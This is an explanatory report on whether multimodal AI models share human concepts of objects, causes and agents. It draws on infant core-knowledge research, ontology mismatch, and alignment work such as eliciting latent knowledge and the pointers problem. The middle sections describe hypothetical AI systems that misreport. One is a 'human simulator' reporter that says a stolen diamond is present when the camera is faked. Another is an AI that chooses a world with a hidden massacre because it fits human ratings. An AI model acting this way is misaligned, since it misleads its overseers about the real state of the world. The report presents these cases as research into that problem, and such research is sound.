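# Testing whether multimodal AI models share human concepts of objects, causes and agents

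## The models under test and the infant research behind the tests

Developmental psychologists have to find out what infants understand without asking them. Over about fifty years, they have developed ways to test whether a four-month-old sees a cup as one object, whether she thinks it still exists when a cloth covers it, and whether she understands that a reaching hand is trying to get something. AI researchers now run versions of these tests on models that process images and video. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, made a general case for borrowing the methods because language models do remarkable things, but it is unclear what abstractions underlie their behaviour.

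Psychologists use the term *object permanence* for the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and does not come out. This is consistent with object permanence, because the ball may have stopped behind the screen. But if the screen then lifts and the ball is not there, the expectation is violated.

Researchers can't question a four-month-old, so they measure how long she looks at things. In the *violation-of-expectation method*, a researcher shows her a bare floor where a ball should be on one trial and the ball in place on another. Longer looking at the bare floor counts as a sign that she expected a ball. If she is old enough to reach, the researcher can also hide a toy and see whether she goes after it. A *vision-language model*, or VLM, takes images or video together with text and answers in words, so researchers can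 question it directly. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, showed such models pairs of videos and asked which one was impossible. A *video predictor* is trained to fill in hidden or future parts of a video and can't answer in words. Garrido and colleagues gave theirs the opening frames, had it predict what came next, and measured how much the prediction differed from the rest of the video. They treated a bigger difference for the impossible video than for its possible twin as the equivalent of a longer look.

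These procedures measure slightly different things. A VLM might have learned from text that balls don't vanish and still lose track of a particular ball in a scene, while a predictor's error can rise for reasons unrelated to the ball.

### Encoder, embedding, probe

All of these models start by turning pictures into numbers. V-JEPA 2, a video predictor built at Meta (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), cuts a video into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. A neural network called the *encoder* then turns each block into a list of numbers, called the block's *embedding*. Training, rather than a person, determines what each number stands for.

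Suppose an embedding has three numbers, though real ones have hundreds or more. In a clip where the ball has stopped behind the screen, the block in the middle of the screen gets the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). In a clip where no ball went behind it, the same block gets (0.2, 0.7, 0.4). A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on embeddings like these. The researcher collects a few hundred clips, labels each one "ball" or "no ball", keeps the encoder unchanged, and fits one weight to each of the three numbers. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0. Then the first clip scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 and the second scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the rule "above zero means ball" classifies both correctly. If the rule also works on clips not used in the fitting, the embedding contains information about whether a ball is behind the screen, even though no pixel in that block shows one.

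Whether the model uses that information is a separate question. Some probes are also more complex than this. To read actions and object categories out of V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a four-layer network on top of it, and a network of that size can do a fair amount of the computation itself.

### Four kinds of system

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, matches images with text. It has one encoder for pictures and another for captions, and training pushed each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other pictures' captions. A researcher can give CLIP a frame and two captions, such as "a ball on the floor" and "an empty floor", and see which caption's embedding is closer to the frame's, but CLIP cannot answer questions. It takes one still image at a time, so its input does not include where the ball was a second earlier.

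A question-answering VLM usually contains this kind of encoder. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to combine an existing language model with a vision encoder such as CLIP's and train the combination until the picture embeddings fit into the space in which the language model represents words. Garrido and colleagues stress that models built this way learn mostly from text and never have to predict video. Unlike infants, a VLM has also very probably been trained on written accounts of the classic infant experiments.

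V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no labels. During training the program hides some of the blocks, and a second network, the predictor, has to produce the embeddings of the hidden blocks from the embeddings of the visible ones. In the notation of Assran and colleagues, training minimises

‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

where x is the video with blocks missing, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks where the gaps are. Ē is a copy of the encoder that trails behind it as a running average, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training may not adjust the target to make the prediction come out right. Without some such device there would be a cheap way to win: give every block the same embedding, and every prediction is perfect and worthless.

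When a model predicts embeddings instead of pixels, its encoder can drop details that are unpredictable and unimportant. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where no model could predict the exact position of each blade of grass and those positions matter little, whereas the path of a moving object is both predictable and worth predicting. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The drawback, which matters for the rest of this report, is that training determines what the encoder drops. If it drops something that people would call an object, the predictor cannot register that object's disappearance. Other video predictors, such as VideoMAE, do fill in the pixels.

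Assran and colleagues then used under 62 hours of robot video to train another predictor that takes a robot arm's movements into account. The system could pick up and place objects with the arm by comparing the predicted results of possible movements with a picture of the goal. It is a *world model* in the sense used here because it predicts how a situation will develop and can therefore be used for planning.

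Video generators, such as Google's Veo, produce a finished film from a text prompt or an opening frame, including details such as grass. The natural test is to show the generator the ball rolling towards the screen and see what it draws once the screen lifts. A person or another program then has to judge the film, which can look good and still get the physics wrong. Assran and colleagues complain that work on generators for robot control has often focused on visual quality rather than on whether the predictions are useful for planning.

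### What infants expect of objects, causes and agents

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies come to perceive objects by acting on the world, as they gradually structure their actions over the first two years (Kellman and Spelke, 1983). His best evidence was that babies younger than eight or nine months do not search for a toy they have just seen someone hide. When they do start searching, they often go back to a place where they have found the toy several times, even after watching someone hide it in another.

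Searching, however, takes planning and coordination as well as knowledge, and a baby might fail because it lacks one of those skills. From the 1980s, Renée Baillargeon and others measured looking instead, and *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* cites her finding of object permanence at three and a half months. Psychologists still disagree about how to reconcile the results from looking with those from reaching.

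Elizabeth Spelke, now at Harvard, proposed a short list of principles behind such results. In the version that Spelke (1994) gave in *Initial knowledge*, young infants reason about inanimate objects by

- cohesion: an object moves as one connected, bounded unit;
- continuity: an object follows a connected, unobstructed path, so it neither jumps from place to place nor passes through another solid thing;
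- contact: objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

In an experiment by Kellman and Spelke that illustrates cohesion, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the babies had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had stood still, the babies looked equally long at both, as though they had formed no view about whether it was whole. If the two ends had moved back and forth together, the babies took them to belong to one rod. Adults see a single rod in either case from the alignment of the ends alone, but the babies relied only on shared motion.

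Young infants also lack some expectations that adults have, and these gaps are just as informative. In the work that Spelke reviewed in 1994, six-month-olds did not expect a moving object to keep to a smooth course, and young infants may not understand that a falling object ends up on a surface. In a study by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe come out by turns from opposite sides of one screen, and were no more surprised to find one object behind it than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but did not use the difference to work out how many objects there were. Infants this age therefore identify an object by its path through space, while adults can also identify it by its kind, such as a duck. A model that gets the right answer by recognising ducks is doing something that adults can do but these infants did not.

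The central claim about causes is the contact principle. In the strict version given by Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998), young infants expect material objects to affect each other's motion if and only if they touch. Shadows are an odd case because a shadow moves with an object it need not be touching. The evidence for the principle includes infants as young as about three months. Infants don't apply it to people. They accept that one person can affect what another does from a distance, so they seem to have at least two versions of the idea of a cause from early on.

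Spelke describes agents as beings that start their own movements and act to achieve goals. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) writes that three-month-olds who have seen an agent change an object by touching it expect the agent's later actions to have a goal and to take an efficient route to it. This early knowledge is limited. Newborns attend as readily to a hen's gait as to a human's, and three-month-olds do not know which goals people usually have.

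Spelke's account of core knowledge has changed over time. *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) listed four principles (cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance), while the précis lists cohesion, continuity and solidity. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) described four systems of early knowledge and a possible fifth; by 2024 Spelke's list had six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Anyone who builds a test of "core knowledge" for machines therefore has to choose which version to use. Li and colleagues arranged their test by Piaget's stages and placed the understanding of what others want in the last stage, years later than the age at which Spelke finds it beginning.

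### Innate or learned?

According to the *core knowledge* hypothesis, infants have early, specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space, and these systems keep working unnoticed in adults. Spelke holds that they are innate. In her *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), a system is innate if it already works in the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. Carey agrees that infants have these early systems but thinks they are too picture-like to produce adult thought by themselves. In her view, children build new concepts by combining and enriching old ones, a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, according to *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026).

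Spelke's 1994 paper contains the argument that matters most for machines. To learn that unsupported objects fall, a child must already be able to recognize that the thing that fell is the thing that lost its support. If infants use the same principles to pick out objects and to reason about them, they could not have learned those principles, because without them they would have had no objects to learn about. Spelke also notes that infants grasp continuity early, though every blink and turn of the head seems to contradict it, and are slow to grasp gravity and inertia, whose effects they see all day. Learning from experience ought to produce the opposite order.

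Animals allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can control everything they see from birth. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in virtual rooms. One group of eight never saw anything pass behind anything else, yet still went to the correct screen when the object they had imprinted on moved out of sight. Another four grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events and no normal ones, they too waited at the screen where the object had gone in. The groups were small, although each chick in the first experiment completed more than 700 trials. Experience still matters, since chicks that grow up with objects jumping about in full view develop impaired object permanence.

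Humans change their expectations more readily, at least when watching a screen. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, Liu and Xu (2025) showed adults and four- to six-year-olds four or six animations of events such as a ball ending up beyond a solid wall. Most then predicted that new objects would do the same. By default they had expected objects to behave normally, and a few adults suspected that someone had edited the videos, so the results may reflect how people treat videos more than how they treat real walls. The same caution may apply to AI models, which are also tested on videos.

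Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler criticize core knowledge for drawing rich conclusions from looking times alone. Spelke replies that studies of reaching support the object findings. Vincent Reid, another critic, suggests that some of the learning happens before birth, from light that reaches the womb. Spelke answers that rats and chicks kept in the dark see the world at least as well as human newborns do. But she also suspects that the fetal brain trains itself, and Wood and colleagues make this idea concrete by pointing out that, before the eyes open, waves of activity cross the retina as bounded patches moving along connected paths. By Spelke's definition, whatever results from these waves is innate because the animal has not yet encountered an object, though an engineer would call the waves training data.

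A network such as V-JEPA starts from random numbers, and its designers write no principles about objects into it or its training task. If it learns to predict that hidden objects persist, then Spelke's argument that such principles could not be learned is wrong about learners in general. The argument might still be right about babies, who may inherit through evolution what the network learns from data. A failure would prove less, because a different network or better data might succeed.

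Garrido and colleagues think it is largely settled that core knowledge need not be hardwired, because their video predictors did better than chance at picking out impossible events, even after training on a single week of video. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, are doubtful. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three children and found that it performed at chance on a newer and harder test. A model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on about a week of video was very close to chance on the same test. The disagreement is partly about which test to believe. Su and colleagues suspect that the models fall short because a camera does not record the child's own movement.

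In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt at a position between nativism and empiricism. Their model learned from 868 hours of children's head-camera video, and one version learned from 132 hours of a single child's. Given one frame and a tenth of the next, it had to predict the rest of that second frame. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of the picture and see which other pixels the model moves with it. Aw and colleagues call this "architectural nativism" because the learning machinery and readout procedures are built in but the content is learned. They see it as a challenge to stronger claims about innate concepts. A defender of Spelke could fairly reply that "find what moves together" is close to the principle of cohesion, and that the researchers wrote it into the readout. But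 the model had to learn for itself which pixels move together, so the result partly supports both sides. The researchers did not test object permanence because the model sees only two frames at a time.

The recordings start too late to show what infants see before the disputed expectations appear at three months. Those that Su and colleagues used begin when the children are six months old, and those used for Aw and colleagues' model begin at about five months.

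## What ontology mismatch is

The ten-month-olds in Xu and Carey's duck-and-shoe study saw what an adult would have seen but seem to have divided it into things differently. An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when a concept in one ontology has no clear counterpart in another.

More ordinary disagreements can produce much the same behavior as an ontology mismatch. Suppose a person asks a household robot whether the ball is still behind the sofa.

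- If the robot says no because it did not see the ball roll there, it has made a factual error. It has the concepts of ball and sofa, and another look would correct it.
- If the robot and the person agree that the ball is there, but the robot sets out to tidy it away and the person wants it left for the dog, they differ in values.
- If the robot answers that the "sphere" is behind the sofa, it is using another word for the same thing.
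- If the robot's model contains only patches of colour and rules for how each patch changes, and nothing in the model persists once the sofa covers a patch, there is an ontology mismatch. None of the model's states amounts to "the ball is still there", and none amounts to "the ball has gone" either.

Shared vocabulary can hide a mismatch. *Alignment Games* (2026), which proposes a framework for people working together with AI, says that collaborators in general may use the same words but interpret the concepts differently. A vision-language model trained on a lot of text about balls could talk about them fluently even if it represented the picture only as patches rather than objects.

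The line between a mismatch and a factual error is not always sharp, because a concept can have a counterpart in another model even when the theory around it is false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma (bad air) and an AI whose model contains viruses. The people are wrong about flu. But if ten guests fall ill after the same party, these people use "miasma" to mean whatever connects the cases, and something real does connect them. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would want it to say that miasma was not the cause.

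A mismatch can also occur when the model uses a concept that people lack. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose detecting this by looking for relationships between known concepts that cannot all be consistent unless there is a further, unnamed concept. They found such relationships in the representations of models trained on real language and vision tasks.

### Counting the objects in a bag

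Paul Christiano has given the problem a formal shape. In his picture, a person's model of the world includes a set S of possible histories of a scene, each of which lists some rigid objects and says how they move. It includes a prior P, which is the probability the person gives each history before looking. And it includes an observation map O, which gives, for each history, the video that a camera would record. An idealised person who sees a video ω discards every history that would have produced a different video, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and reads off the answer to a question q:

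HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI has its own histories S′, prior P′ and observation map O′. Both observation maps take histories to the same set of possible videos, which is all the two models must have in common.

The person asks how many objects are in a bag. In her model the contents are rigid objects, so the answer is always a whole number. The AI's model instead contains only small parts that can shift gradually between being separate and belonging to a whole. Suppose it tracks eight parts and gives each pair a bond, from 0 (they move independently) to 1 (they always move together). To answer the question, the AI needs a map c from its own states to the person's. An obvious choice is to join any two parts whose bond is above 0.5 and count the resulting clumps.

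Suppose that after watching the video the AI gives a probability of 0.6 to a state with two clumps of four parts, 0.3 to a state with a clump of three and a clump of five, and 0.1 to a state with three clumps. The map sends the first two of these to "two objects", so the AI should answer "two", with probability 0.9. In symbols:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

If the bag instead holds two lumps of soft clay pressed together, and the bonds between the lumps are all exactly 0.5, a cut-off of 0.4 gives one object and a cut-off of 0.6 gives two. Even if the AI knows every bond perfectly, looking at the clay again would not settle the count, because the count depends on how we decide to translate bonds into objects.

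*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding c, which means working out which parts of a model's internal representation correspond to given human concepts. The rule used for the bag, that parts which move together make one object, is one small piece of c. Aw and colleagues wrote nearly the same rule into their readout by hand, but nobody knows how to write most of the rest of c.

Even a good map loses information. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the person's does not, c may turn a detailed account of an infection into "Alice is sick", and whatever else the bacteria do will look like noise to her. The map has to keep the structure that the person relies on. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, "is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Nothing in the fields stays the same for a minute, but the AI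 should still say yes, because the chair's persistence is the person's explanation of why it looks the same. If somebody had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be wrong to say that the chair had just been sitting there. Object permanence tests use a simpler form of this distinction.

Christiano and colleagues worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which part of a network's computation involves nothing that people would recognise as concepts, than about mismatches over fundamental physics. They do not expect AI systems to differ from people mainly over physics.

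### The diamond and the camera

The obvious way to get the map is to train the AI to answer questions in human terms, so that it learns the translation in the process. Most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about why it might learn the wrong translation.

Its main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI has a predictor that uses the camera feed and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI learns to choose actions that lead to such videos. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take this into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it has information about the tampering that the people watching lack.

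The builders could add a second output to the network, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can only train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, so they let a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious run the vault for a while. Two quite different reporters would answer all of these questions correctly.

The *direct translator* uses the predictor's representation of the situation. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of the person's values matches them.

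The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
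| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters are correct in the first three rows, so they have the same training loss, and the data gives no reason to prefer either. They differ only in the last row, the case the builders wanted a reporter for. The builders could not have included that row in the training data, because they would have labelled it wrongly.

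In Christiano's notation, the human simulator has replaced c with another map:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The map c* goes from the AI's state to the video, and from the video back into the human model. It sends both a real diamond and a faked one to "real", because the two videos are identical, whereas the intended map c sends the real one to "real" and the faked one to "fake". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists among its honourable mentions a strategy that would use such pairs of worlds to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening.

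*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the result. If the people giving feedback make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, then every model that does as well as possible on that feedback is a simulator, since an honest model would score worse for disagreeing with the mistakes. Even if the feedback is perfect on the training cases, a method that judges models only by their behaviour may still produce the simulator, as long as the evaluators would make mistakes somewhere outside those cases. The theorem does not establish how often this would happen.

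Their proof assumes that the person and the AI use the same variables, so a human simulator can arise without any ontology mismatch. A mismatch gives a reason to expect one, because it makes honest translation harder. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. Their AI models the individual cells. Their imaginary people see only how many cells are alive in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and they talk about a handful of objects, such as a "D", which moves diagonally at speed 1. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the people's rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program,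 and a training method that favours simple programs would tend to find it.

The example is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty lies in ontology identification, saying it could be 50% or 5%.

The same doubt applies to any vision-language model that correctly says a hidden ball is still there. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction between translator and simulator to language models and makes a fairly optimistic case that there is something to translate. It cites earlier work showing that models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and that researchers could find information about truth in a network's internal activity without using labels. On this evidence, models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

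### Ontological crises

An AI that learns may also replace its own ontology, and then a goal that made sense under the old one may refer to nothing in the new one. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can no longer work out how good any state of the world is, even though it has lost no information.

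De Blanc's remedy is again a map between models. If U assigns a value to each state of the old model, and φ translates states of the new model into states of the old one, then U∘φ (first translate, then evaluate) assigns a value to each state of the new model. To choose φ, he looked for a translation that would work in both directions. Starting from either model, translating a state into the other, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly.

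He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four squares, its goal is to be at the right end, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best φ from ten runs of the search matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. This preserved the agent's goal, with the new right end worth 1 and every other square worth 0.

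The method would have worked less well with a different goal. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same φ would have given the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the third only 0.496, so the agent would have gone to the fourth. That is correct if its programmers meant "next to the right end", but wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so the programmers never had to choose between them. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would be too slow for large models.

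Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *ontology identification* gives a case where the choice is harder to dismiss as a technicality. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms. The AI then learns that atoms have nuclei. Common sense suggests that "carbon" should now mean a nucleus with six protons, but it is unclear whether carbon-14 should count, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Knowing everything about neutrons would not settle this, because the question is about what the goal was for. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds are made of parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. A difference in values was easy to tell from a mismatch in the case of the robot and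 the ball, but it is harder here because choosing the translation means making a value judgement.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a sensor reading or reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

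### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the same observation about people. Their values are mostly about *latent variables*, which a model infers rather than observes directly. Eyes detect light, and people infer from it that they are looking at a tree or that a friend is happy. Yet people want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy.

Wentworth's opening example shows what goes wrong when an AI learns from observations alone. The AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. World A has no massacre, world B has a massacre that is in the news, and world C has a massacre that no journalist finds out about. If she values a world without a massacre at 1 and a world with one at 0, the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. But she sees only the pictures, so she gives them 1, 0 and 1. An AI that fits a goal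 to her rankings learns that she dislikes news of massacres. If C is slightly easier to bring about than A, it will choose C.

More pictures would help with this mistake, but we would still have to specify what the AI should have been learning. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds. For example, a person may sincerely want the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, and may not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. An AI that plans with her model will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so her goal has nothing to refer to. Ghosts are an extreme case, but the same difficulty arises with any concept that people value and the AI's model lacks, which is why some researchers argue that machines must share our concepts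 before they can share our values.

Most human concepts may have counterparts in AI models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin with an old worry of the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have quite different internal structures. They then point out that language works anyway. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible unless they had already picked out most of the things the word might mean.

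Their theorem gives the condition under which a translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations. Each explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, and once its value is known, neither observation gives any more information about the other. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, if and only if she could work out its value from either observation alone. The standard example is temperature. Two widely separated samples of a gas at equilibrium each reveal the temperature, and once it is known, neither sample gives any more information about the other. The condition has to be this strict because Bob could use either observation itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of that observation.

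The result still holds approximately if its conditions hold only approximately. It covers a bicycle's colour, since any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle's frame shows it, but it does not cover the diamond in the vault if the observations are frames of the camera's video. No frame of a perfectly faked video shows whether the diamond is there. The predictor may well have a variable for the real diamond, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

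## What it means for a model to share a human concept

Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it has a counterpart to a human concept, and the right test depends on what they would accept as a counterpart. A container, for example, is roughly a thing that holds other things inside it and takes them along when it moves. At least five findings could lead someone to say that a model shares this concept.

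In the weakest sense, a model shares a human concept if it judges ordinary cases the same way people do. For example, it calls a cup, a bucket and a suitcase containers, but not a plate or a hammer.

The model might also agree with people about odd cases. A bucket with no bottom looks like a container from the side but can't hold anything. A sieve holds marbles but not water. People may be unsure whether a cup filled with concrete is still a container, and a model that shares the concept should presumably be unsure too.

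Sharing a concept could also mean that the model finds the same questions hard as people do and makes the same mistakes. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) contains a mistake that people would be unlikely to make. A model read that box one contains box two and that box two contains an orange apple, and it extracted these relations correctly. But when asked where the apple was relative to box one, it answered "below" and "right" instead of "inside". When it worked from a fuller version of the same layout, it answered "inside" but still added "below". A person might lose track of six nested boxes, but probably not two. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

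Two systems that agree on an object's category may still disagree about which other objects it resembles. For example, both could classify a thermos flask as a container, but one could judge it more similar to a rolling pin, which has roughly the same shape, and the other to a lunchbox, which is also a container.

The last and most demanding finding concerns the model's internal states. Suppose someone drops a toy into a box and carries the box to the kitchen. A person who saw this expects the toy to be in the kitchen and goes there to get it. A model shares the concept in this sense if an internal state represents the toy as being in the box, and that same state leads the model to predict that the toy is now in the kitchen and to send a robot there. A researcher could test this by replacing that state with the one the model has when the box is empty and checking whether the prediction and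 the plan both change.

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as four imaginary systems show.

| Imaginary system | Ordinary cases | Odd cases | Difficulty and errors | Similarity | Role in prediction and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares outlines with stored pictures of cups, boxes and buckets | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Has learned from text what people say about containers, but loses the toy when the box moves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
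| Simulates the physics of a room exactly, and groups objects by weight | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reproduces the answers, right and wrong, that children gave in a quiz about containers | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The physics simulator fails the comparison with human errors because it handles ten nested boxes as easily as one. Someone who wanted a robot to fetch the toy would probably still prefer the simulator to the other three.

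### Why a few questions are enough for people

Teachers ask a pupil a few questions about a concept and conclude from her answers that she has understood it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this works for people and may not work for language models. They represent each way of understanding a concept as a function f, which assigns 1 to everything that counts as an example under that understanding and 0 to everything else. The correct function is f\*. People could misunderstand a concept in an enormous number of ways, but in practice they do so in only a few, so an examiner needs just enough questions to rule those out. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

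Suppose people misunderstand "container" in only two ways. Some think that anything hollow is a container, and others think that a container must have a lid. A question about a drainpipe detects the first mistake and a question about an open bucket detects the second, so a person who answers both correctly understands the concept. Now suppose a model has learned that a container is anything with a handle. It answers both questions correctly but also calls a hammer a container. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*. The model's interpretation, f, agrees with the correct one, f\*, on the keystone (here, the two questions) but not everywhere.

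"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half expected from guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. Some of these failures may be ones people share, since someone who can define a Shakespearean sonnet may still write a bad one. The models are also out of date, but the point about keystones doesn't depend on their scores.

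### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, which is what a system knows, from *performance*, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A system can perform well without competence, or have competence and still perform badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes an exam by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that researchers look for both kinds of gap in people, but almost only for the first in language models.

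*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) addresses the neglected direction. In one of its examples, image classifiers confidently labelled patterns of noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", which seemed to prove that machine vision was nothing like human vision. But the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "meaningless stripes". When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same images and made them choose from such labels too, people chose the machines' labels more often than chance would predict.

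Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that a language model's test score, like a child's, depends on both its knowledge and the extra demands of the task. Some small models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, yet did badly when asked which sentences were grammatical.

If a failure remains after a researcher removes an obstacle to success, the case for a real difference gets stronger. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so psychologists raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone saw a parallel in a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but remained at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes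 were the same. The pictures were simple, and people and machines had the same two possible answers, so he could find no superficial explanation for the failure. Those networks are long obsolete, but the study shows that a system can learn to recognize insideness, the relation most closely tied to containers, without learning to recognize sameness, which seems just as basic to us.

Hidden competence can also be used to excuse any failure. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin that sets some limits: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success would not be a coincidence. Because "appropriate conditions" could cover many things, a defender of the model should at least have to name the obstacle, so that somebody can remove it and see whether the score goes up. Humans and models should also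 be tested under equally favorable conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of an unequal comparison, in which human participants get instructions and practice trials but the models get neither.

### Advice from the study of babies and animals

Frank compares the study of language models to first contact with aliens, and points out that developmental psychologists have spent years studying another kind of alien, the human child. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell took up the comparison in a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles. She thinks perhaps the most important is to look for other explanations when a system succeeds, and to design control experiments that test them. She says AI researchers largely ignore this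 principle.

Her first case is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

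The infant research that AI researchers borrow from has had similar trouble. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and afterwards nearly all the babies reached for the helper. Five years later another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only when it was helped. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the hinderer, the babies preferred the hinderer. The original study's first author replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. So a machine may pass an infant test that never measured what its designers thought it did. Some test batteries for AI now include controls from the start, by pairing an item with a lookalike that has the opposite answer.

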